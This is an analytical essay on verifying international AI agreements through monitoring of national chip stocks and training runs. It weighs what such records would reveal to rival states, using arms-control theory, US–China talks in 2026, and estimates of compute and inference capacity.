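# What a Rival Learns from Verified Data on National AI Compute and Training Runs

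## What AI monitoring would record, and what a rival could read from it

If states ever agree to limit advanced AI, each will want to check that the others are complying. Researchers have proposed ways to do this in some detail, and most of their proposals would record how many specialised AI chips a country has, where they are, and what the largest groups of them are doing. A rival could use the same records to judge how strong the country's AI might become. Anything monitoring reveals beyond whether a state is complying is called collateral information.

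A state that holds back alone may fall behind, so it has little reason to accept limits unless it can see others obeying them. On these grounds, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, that states might not reach an agreement at all unless it can be verified.

### Why compute is countable

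An AI chip is a processor that does huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, which is most of the computing a modern AI system needs. Compute is the computing capacity of these chips. A state's compute stock is all the AI chips that its companies and agencies hold on a given date.

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do roughly a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) FLOPs per second in a number format common in training, or a little under 10²⁰ in a day of running nonstop. Because chips vary in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with twice the throughput of an H100 counts as two. The conversion leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, even though its larger memory lets it run many large models faster.

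An AI model is a very long list of numbers. A training run sets those numbers by repeatedly passing data through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. Frontier training runs, the largest of their time, occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The size of a run in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the running time in seconds, and the fraction of top speed they reach in practice.

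Inference means running a finished model to do work, such as answering questions or writing software. Most AI chips can handle both training and inference, so a rival can't tell from a chip count alone whether the owner is building its next model or selling the use of its current one.

Progress in AI also depends on algorithms, data and skilled people, but those are hard to count. A new training method can leave a country with anyone who knows it. Chips are physical and expensive, and few firms can make the advanced ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) chose to track chips through their supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They expect covert data centres to be hard to find, and advances in distributed training to let many sites work as one.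 They also list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties, since a better method needs fewer operations for the same result.

### The records that verification would create

Monitoring starts with the state declaring how many chips it holds at each site. International inspectors then visit, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote check, in which a chip, or a second processor beside it, exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. A cautious state would prefer this to a visit because it may reveal only a chip's general location. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

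An inventory goes out of date soon after the count, so verifiers also need records of transfers. These would track chips from the factory to the data centre and between data centres, and an unexplained gap would suggest smuggling. Because the records are dated, a rival that saw them all could work out how a state's stock grew month by month, without waiting for the annual total.

Monitoring would also record declarations of large training runs. If an agreement banned runs above some number of FLOP, a developer would have to disclose at least the number of chips and the running time to show that a run fell below the limit. A verifier who wanted to check on site would also need the location and dates. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart are less sure that small sites can go unmonitored, because a state could cheat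 by spreading one banned run across many of them. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might need monitoring.

In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and when. A verifier re-runs some of the listed work in a data centre that both sides trust and compares the results. If the register passes these checks, the operator can argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to conceal a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of evidence for such checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electrical power.

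Monitoring would also produce records from people, including inspectors' reports, staff interviews and any disclosures by whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work as separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation that the others miss.

Physical inspections could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues think that personnel-based methods need relatively little preparation. But many of the technical methods do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the devices on and near chips until research advances considerably. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because greater access, such as inspection, can often substitute for missing technology. This is a problem for a state worried about collateral information,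 because an agreement signed soon would rely on foreign inspectors and detailed declarations, while the devices that might return only a yes or no mostly exist only as proposals.

All of these except intelligence work are cooperative monitoring, which the monitored state permits. Unilateral monitoring, which needs no permission, includes intelligence work and the satellite images that outsiders already use to make estimates about some data centres.

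### Who would see what

An agreement could send some records to a neutral body instead of to the rival. That body would check the details and pass on only its finding. The table shows one plausible way to divide the records, based on what each check requires. No states have agreed on such a division.

| Record | Likely contents | What the rival needs | What a neutral body could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
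| Chip inventory | Chip types and numbers at each site | The total, or confirmation that it is under a cap | The breakdown by site |
| Transfers | Dates, origins and destinations | Notice of missing chips | The shipment log |
| Large-run declaration | Site, chips, start date, planned length | Confirmation that the run is under the limit | The site and the schedule |
| Chip-use register | Which work ran on which chips, and when | A verdict on unexplained chip-hours | The register itself |
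| Inspections | Counts, camera footage, interview notes | A finding | The raw material |

The division assumes that each side trusts the neutral body both to keep secrets and to find cheating. A great power might well reject this arrangement and insist on sending its own inspectors, who would see the building's layout, cooling equipment and staff as well as the chips. Baker and colleagues propose, as a partial solution, monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and that would analyse the data confidentially.

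Even if the custodian of the monitoring data leaks nothing, a rival can still learn from what is public. If the agreement caps each state at a million H100e and inspectors report that a state is complying, the rival has an upper bound on that state's compute. If a state that was well below the cap later argues for raising it, the rival can infer that the state probably has, or plans to have, much more compute than before. Arms-control negotiators faced this transparency–security tradeoff long before AI. A state has to reveal enough to prove its compliance without revealing so much that it endangers its security.

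### Where the US–China talks stand

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states provides for verifying compute. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, and neither government has put compute on its public agenda.

The US and China began the dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. That month Bessent also proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The offer did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By 26 September both governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House and Chinese statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's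 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose in nearly the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. They differ mainly in that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

Bessent gave a fuller list on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two governments can compare such methods for years without either learning how many chips or how much computing capacity the other has.

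Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

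UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. It is unclear whether that round took place or what resulted from it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared at the start of December, days before the presidents were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that several US companies have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. The accord is separate from these talks and binds no foreign government. The milestones in that report cover model behaviour and the companies' own controls, not how many chips they have.

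The two governments are also openly fighting over compute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the limits four days later and said that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Apart from its use in checking any AI limit, a verified count of China's chips would therefore show Washington how well its export controls work and where chips are getting through.

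### A specimen declaration

There is no real declaration to study, so the one below is invented. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any country's holdings.

| Item | Declared figure |
|---|---|
| Compute stock | 1,000,000 H100e |
| Stock a year earlier | 400,000 H100e |
| Site 1 | 500,000 H100e |
| Site 2 | 250,000 H100e |
| Site 3 | 150,000 H100e |
| Site 4 | 100,000 H100e |
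| Large training runs | One, at Site 2, on 200,000 H100e |
| Start of the run | 1 March |
| Planned length | 90 days |

This section assumes that inspectors have confirmed the figures and that the rival sees all of them. This is the most revealing case, and a neutral custodian could reduce what the rival sees.

Over 90 days, this state's million H100e supply 90 million chip-days. The declared run uses 200,000 H100e for the whole period, or 18 million chip-days, a fifth of the total. Compute accounting would require the state to show that none of the other 72 million went into a second, undeclared run. Those chip-days may have gone to inference for paying customers, small experiments or military work, or the chips may have sat idle. A full register would be more sensitive than anything in the specimen because it would expose this mix.

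A rival might draw three inferences from the declaration itself. The first is from total compute to capability. A million H100e sets the state's capability ceiling, the most it could train or run. A rival would like to use that ceiling to forecast how good the state's models can be, but that is much harder than calculating the FLOP, which takes only multiplication.

A rival could try to work out timelines and priorities from the run's schedule. A 90-day run starting on 1 March would end in late May, so a new model might follow in the summer. The run takes up four-fifths of Site 2, and a rival would want to know why the largest site, which has twice the capacity, hosts no declared run.

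Last, a rival might try to infer intentions from growth in the state's compute stock. The stock has risen by 600,000 H100e in a year, to two and a half times its earlier size. A nervous rival might conclude that the state is preparing for a race or a war, but the stock would also grow this much if the state's companies had found many customers.

Each inference can be sound and still matter little. A rival with good satellite images and sales data may already have estimated the stock at about a million. The marginal information, meaning what the verified figure adds to what the rival already knew or could estimate, is then small. The information is decisive only if it would materially change who prevails in a war, a crisis or an arms race, or how much the winner loses or spends.

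## When disclosure weakens the state that discloses

Judging whether a disclosure is decisive means working out what a rival could do with it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman's model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) helps with this, though it is about weapons. They ask why states seldom agree to limit their arms when an agreement would spare both sides the expense, and attribute this to the transparency–security tradeoff. Their model gives the conditions under which this tradeoff prevents a deal.

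### The monitoring state and the arming state

Two states disagree over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. One, the arming state, could build a new military capability, and the other, the monitoring state, wants to know whether it is doing so. In each period, the monitoring state either starts a conflict or offers a division of the stakes. The arming state chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can secretly fund an attempt to arm, which may fail. Once an attempt succeeds, both sides know it, and the arming state can demand a larger share from then on.

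Coe and Vaynman count invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup and arms racing as conflict because each is a costly way for the monitoring state to preserve its relative power. So a disclosure can hurt the arming state without any fighting if it helps the rival race more cheaply.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed to monitoring and tries to arm, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the arming state gains nothing by hiding its attempts, since its rival fully expects them. It stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

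Under a closed deal, one state promises not to arm, and its rival checks with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Under an open deal, the first state also helps its rival check, for example by admitting inspectors. An open deal must be transparent enough that the risk of getting caught deters cheating. It must also be secure enough that the rival would rather keep the deal than exploit what its inspectors learn. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states can't make an open deal.

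Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state could accept as much inspection as its rival wanted without losing anything.

In the model, a disclosure reduces the disclosing state's security only to the extent that it raises the monitoring state's conflict value, which is what that state expects to gain from a conflict minus what it expects to lose. The increase is measured against what the monitoring state could do with its own intelligence, so only information that adds to that intelligence can do harm. Coe and Vaynman also assume that disclosures never favour the state that makes them, because a state would already have published anything that did.

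In the model, information is decisive if it materially raises the value of conflict to the monitoring state, either by improving its chances of winning or by reducing what it would lose. A deal can survive some increase in that value, and the model shows how much.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The stakes are worth 1 in each period, and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so all periods together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

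| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor (weight of the next period) | 0.9 |
| Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| Arming state's conflict value | 3.5 |
| Arming state's conflict value once newly armed | 5 |
| Monitoring state's conflict value, with no openness | 4.5 |

Both states will compare any deal with what they would get without one. With no deal, the arming state keeps paying for attempts until one succeeds, at an expected cost of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.36. That leaves 9.64 to share, while a conflict would leave only 4.5 + 3.5 = 8, so the monitoring state tolerates the arming. The arming state gets its conflict value, 3.5, and the monitoring state gets the other 6.14.

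A deal would save the 0.36, and the monitoring state can use that saving to reward compliance. It can take the reward away if it detects an attempt, or if an attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. Where p is the chance of detecting an attempt in a given period, cheating doesn't pay if

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8p) × 0.36 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (5 − 3.5) − 0.1

The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose by cheating. The right side, which comes to 0.17, is what it can expect to gain from one secret attempt. The condition holds if p, the probability that cheating is detected, is at least about 0.41. If satellites and spies already detect cheating that often, a closed deal is enough, and no one has to admit inspectors.

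Suppose they don't, and the arming state opens up. Let W be the monitoring state's conflict value once it has the inspectors' information. Coe and Vaynman show in their Proposition 3 that the deal also needs

1 + 0.9W − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3.5) ≤ 10

The 1 is the current period's stakes, which the two states have already divided. The term 0.9W is what the monitoring state could get by starting a conflict next period. The rest is what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, after subtracting the 0.1. If these add up to more than the 10 available, no division can keep both states in the deal. The inequality holds as long as W is no more than about 6.3.

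The condition holds if a disclosure raises the monitoring state's conflict value from 4.5 to 5, which makes the left side 8.82, but fails if the disclosure raises it to 7, which makes the left side 10.62. The rise to 5 changes nothing, because the monitoring state could already get 6.14 by tolerating the arming and wouldn't start a conflict for 5. Above 6.14, its threat to start a conflict becomes credible, and the detection requirement also changes, by an amount that depends on how badly openness has hurt the arming state.

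Whether disclosure breaks the deal therefore depends as much on the monitoring state's initial conflict value as on the size of the increase. If that value had been 6 before any inspection, an increase of 0.4 would have been enough to break the deal. A state can safely reveal very little when its rival already finds conflict tempting.

Real states would have to apply this in both directions. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both sides arm and monitor, and find that no open deal is possible if the tradeoff is too severe for either side.

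### What governments feared inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers.

Saddam Hussein feared being overthrown, and weapons inspections could expose how he was protected. UN inspectors had to establish that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while the United States was covertly helping his opponents at home. A thorough search meant entering the palaces where he lived and questioning the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign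 of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation for the obstruction, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still be armed, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against.

Between the wars, Britain feared that inspectors would see how weak it was. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyard. Limits on armies and air forces needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, but Britain refused to admit them. Some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers worried mainly that France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might stop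 believing that promise. Disclosure can also weaken a state by making its allies lose confidence in it. This harm doesn't fit the model well, because France was hardly going to use the information to attack Britain.

In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile and bomber forces. The United States proposed inspections and the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, American officials were also privately uneasy, since inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defences. SALT I, the arms agreement the two countries signed in 1972, needed no inspectors because it limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, which satellites could count. It did not limit the missiles themselves.

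Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that success, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023) later gave a different explanation in *Dual Use Deception*. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962 but couldn't separate the space programme from the missile programme, which used the same rockets and facilities. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Both explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for AI. Sharper satellite images won't help much if two activities look the same from outside the building.

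The last Cold War case is the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites alone couldn't verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants with secrets about stealth technology and radar. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured each missile's second stage, where the two differed, without revealing much else.

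Soviet leaders were also changing their minds about how much inspections would harm them. Coe and Vaynman's appendix describes a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which the head of the General Staff objected that foreign inspectors would see the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals but hardly affect the balance of power.

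These histories are good evidence that the tradeoff worried officials, but weaker evidence that it alone stopped any deal, because governments had other reasons to refuse. In 1964, for instance, the Soviet Union had fewer missiles and bombers than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 kinds of weapon technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When the two look alike, a verifier has to inspect more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will learn about much more than the treaty covers.

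Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. They include drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970, and find almost no successful arms control agreements covering them. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, yet many states accept intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to its narrow range of uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but raised no fears about the rest of their defences.

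Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude AI chips because they cover whole weapons, not components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the technologies they left out would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but add that states have had little to gain from limiting them. By these tests, AI compute looks close to the dead zone, since the same chips can serve a bank or an army. But a limit on large training runs doesn't require separating military work from civilian work. The verifier has to tell a large training run from a large amount of inference, and whether it can do that without reading the workload is a technical question that the history of arms control can't settle.

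Better monitoring technology doesn't always help either. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that it makes agreements easier if it improves what a state can see from outside, since the monitored state then gives away nothing extra. Commercial satellites can even make inspections safer, because inspectors can't reveal a base's location once anyone can buy a picture of it. In the model's terms, the satellites have already raised the rival's conflict value, so the inspectors add less to it.

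Vaynman asks whether a monitored state can limit what equipment used inside its borders collects and confirm that the limit holds. She calls this demonstrable control. A fixed camera offers a good deal of it, because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. An inspector offers less, because the host can confiscate the notes but can't check what the inspector remembers.

AI makes it harder to monitor a state without exposing its secrets. A monitored state used to have a fair idea of what it had to hide. If its rival can use AI to combine small disclosures with everything else it has collected, the state can't easily tell which disclosures are dangerous. The rival could try to reassure it by explaining how its AI works, but that would reveal the rival's own secrets. AI can also produce convincing false images, which makes cheating easier to hide and gives the monitoring state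 a reason to ask for more access. Vaynman raised the concern about combining disclosures in 2021, and it is stronger now because AI has become much better at this sort of analysis.

### Daley's feedback loop

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this work to AI compute. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it, but neither has to stop training. The two states would exchange warnings, and each could avoid some of the harm of being surprised.

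Daley thinks both states might accept reciprocal warning if they expect development to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. An emergency effort to catch up would also have to cost more than secrecy was worth. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, since warning its rival would help the rival catch up. Daley's case depends on what each government believes about the race. He assumes that a bargain is possible and does not try to prove it.

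To check a declared run, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, the connections between chips, how busy they are, network traffic and the workload itself. Daley lists what else these records could give away:

- how quickly the state can mobilise compute, and where its bottlenecks are
- which sites do national-security work
- how a leading laboratory organises its training
- how often the laboratory runs experiments, which a series of bare compliance reports could reveal
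- how reliable the country's computing is, judging from outages

A rival could combine verified data on compute and training runs with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research to estimate when new models are due. It could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so the monitored state has to consider what future analysis might reveal.

Daley's main claim is that these problems worsen one another. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and make the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it helps monitors spy as well as detect cheating, so a stronger monitor could leave less room for a deal.

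He takes the argument about domestic politics from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

The loop is plausible, but Daley offers no case in which all of it has run, and the opposite happened in the INF talks. Fear of spying led the United States to ask for less access and build a scanner that revealed less, and Soviet resistance eased. It helped that the two missiles differed in a dimension a scanner could measure. A compute verifier would need an equally narrow sign of a forbidden run. Daley asks for something like this, which he calls filterability, meaning that the monitored state should be able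 to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this can work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

### If neither side knows what a disclosure is worth

Coe and Vaynman assume that each state knows everything about the game except whether the other is secretly arming. The arming state therefore knows exactly how much its rival would gain from inspections, and the rival knows how much the arming state would lose. Their own cases cast doubt on this assumption. American officials largely failed to see how much inspections threatened Saddam, so they misread his refusal as a sign of guilt. Within a few years, Soviet leaders revised their view of how much inspections would harm their own country, though its forces had changed little.

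With AI compute, states would probably know even less. Nobody can say with much confidence how much a given amount of extra compute would shift military power, or what a rival could extract from a register of chip use. In the example above, suppose the arming state can't tell whether opening its register would raise the rival's conflict value to 5 or to 7. It could then make two mistakes that can't happen in the model. If it assumes 7, it refuses, and both states lose a workable deal if the true figure is 5. If it assumes 5 and the true figure is 7, it gives access to a rival that would rather exploit the register than keep the deal.

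A state that had trained a much stronger AI model might prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying or research. Its rival could then discover the cheating only through monitoring. Coe and Vaynman assume instead that everyone learns immediately when a state has armed, because the state wants to use its new bargaining power.

Joint technical work could make some of these values less uncertain. Vaynman suggests that rivals build monitoring tools together from the start, so that both understand what the tools can collect. Daley wants joint tests of what candidate systems detect and what they leak, before governments settle their negotiating positions. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas for monitoring a nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and he thinks governments won't have that long with AI.

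## Compute totals and the limit they place on capability

It is easier to estimate what a rival would gain from a verified chip total than from a chip-use register, because the rival can start by calculating the most compute the chips could supply. The rival would then have to judge how close the state is likely to come to that limit, and how good the state's models would be at that limit.

### From chips to a training run

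Suppose a well-run training job reaches 35% of the H100's top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The specimen state's million H100e would then deliver

1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run on every chip would use about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The run would pass 10²⁷ FLOP after about 33 days.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took more. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, but says all such figures are estimates because the big AI companies don't publish the details.

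By these estimates, the specimen's declared run is about the size of Grok 4's training run. In 90 days, the whole stock could supply nearly three times the compute used to train Astra, or about 130 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Astra's training run provides a rough check on the method. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each does the arithmetic of about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that training lasted 90 to 120 days. At 35% of top speed, 100,000 such chips would perform between 6 × 10²⁶ and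 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, a little under the published estimate. This agreement is only weak support for the method, because the published estimate may be based on the same chip count.

The 35% is the least reliable number in the calculation. Chips fall short of their top speed mostly because they wait for data, either from their own memory or from other chips working on the same model. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which the H100 reached 70–75% of its rated speed on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Thousands of chips working together reach a lower percentage because they must keep exchanging results.

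The share also depends on the phase of training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and problem-solving, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% of top speed for pre-training in its estimates of what two Chinese companies spent. It assumes 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, though its appendix uses 1–10%. These figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China.

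Newer systems reach a larger share of their chips' listed speed. iXBT's *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained a model on 12,288 of its latest Blackwell chips at 1,060 trillion FLOP per second each. This is about 42% of the 2,500 trillion that Blablová and Rahman list for that chip. The speed varied from 883 to 1,258 trillion, or 35% to 50%, depending on the length of the text passages used in training. Nvidia was demonstrating its own software on its own chips, so these figures are probably close to the best anyone can do today.

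| Chips in the run | Share of top speed | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e (the declared run) | 35% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 500,000 H100e (all of Site 1) | 35% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |

Using the whole stock for one run would mean linking four sites. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale with GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, reports that OpenAI trained it across several clusters because, according to chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian, no single cluster could supply enough compute. Distance and slow connections between the sites would probably make the specimen state's run slower. The state could avoid this by using only Site 1, which could still perform more computation in 90 days than any run in the published estimates used.

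A single site can now also hold a million H100e. iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Colossus 2, Musk's data centre in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s at the start of November.

The sum depends on two choices that are partly matters of definition, the running time and the number format. A 180-day run would double the ceiling, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The sum uses 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which is twice as high for the H100, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Developers can train some models in 8-bit, as MiniMax, one of the companies Denain and Wu studied, has done. But 8-bit operations are less precise, so twice as many of them don't amount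 to twice the training. An agreement that capped runs in FLOP would have to specify the format, because the same run could be under the limit in one format and over it in the other.

### How many copies the stock could run

A similar calculation gives the ceiling on inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips do roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every number in the model that is used. Many large models leave most of their numbers unused for any given token. The model in Nvidia's demonstration has 2 trillion numbers, arranged in specialised blocks, and the input determines which blocks are used.

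Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, so that each token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Inference usually reaches a lower share of peak speed than training does, and 10% is a plausible guess. One H100e would then perform 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, enough for 250 tokens per second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, much faster than a person types, one H100e can run five copies and the specimen's whole stock of 1 million H100e can run 5 million. During the declared training run, the remaining 800,000 H100e can run 4 million copies.

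Those totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since a model ten times as large would cut 5 million copies to 500,000. The ratio between states is more certain, because a state with twice as many similar chips can run about twice as many copies of any given model. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China and infers that the United States could deploy ten times as many AI "employees".

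H100e leaves out memory, though, an omission that matters most in inference. To generate each token, a chip has to read every number the calculation uses from memory, and it does little arithmetic on each. According to Blablová and Rahman, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3,300 gigabytes per second, so it can read its whole memory about 41 times a second. A model that fills the memory and uses all of it for every token can therefore generate at most about 41 tokens a second for any one user, however fast the chip's arithmetic. Operators can generate more tokens each time the chip reads the model by serving many users at once, but they still need memory for each user's conversation.

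Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but reads memory very quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 for inference. The same article counts about 1.5 million H20s in China as only 224,000 H100e. If an H20 is worth at least one H100 for inference, this count understates their inference capacity by a factor of nearly seven.

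Compute totals can also overstate capability. The Chinese company Biren designed a chip, the BR100, whose arithmetic is slightly faster than the H100's, so it would count as a little over one H100e. But it reads memory only half as fast and exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast. Biren never made it in large numbers, but a stock of such chips would be less capable than its H100e total implied. Weak software has a similar effect. Blablová and Rahman describe Huawei's as unstable and poorly documented, which makes large training runs on its chips slower and more expensive.

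If a neutral body gave the rival only a total in H100e, the rival's estimate of the state's inference capacity could be several times too high or too low. To correct it, the rival would need the number of each type of chip, which is in the inventory that the neutral body might not share.

Even when an estimate uses the right chip types, the number of copies a state can run changes over time. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of that fall may come from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't let anyone run more copies on the same hardware. The rest comes from changes that do, so the specimen state could probably run several times as many copies of an equally good model a year later without buying more chips.

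### Compute already in use

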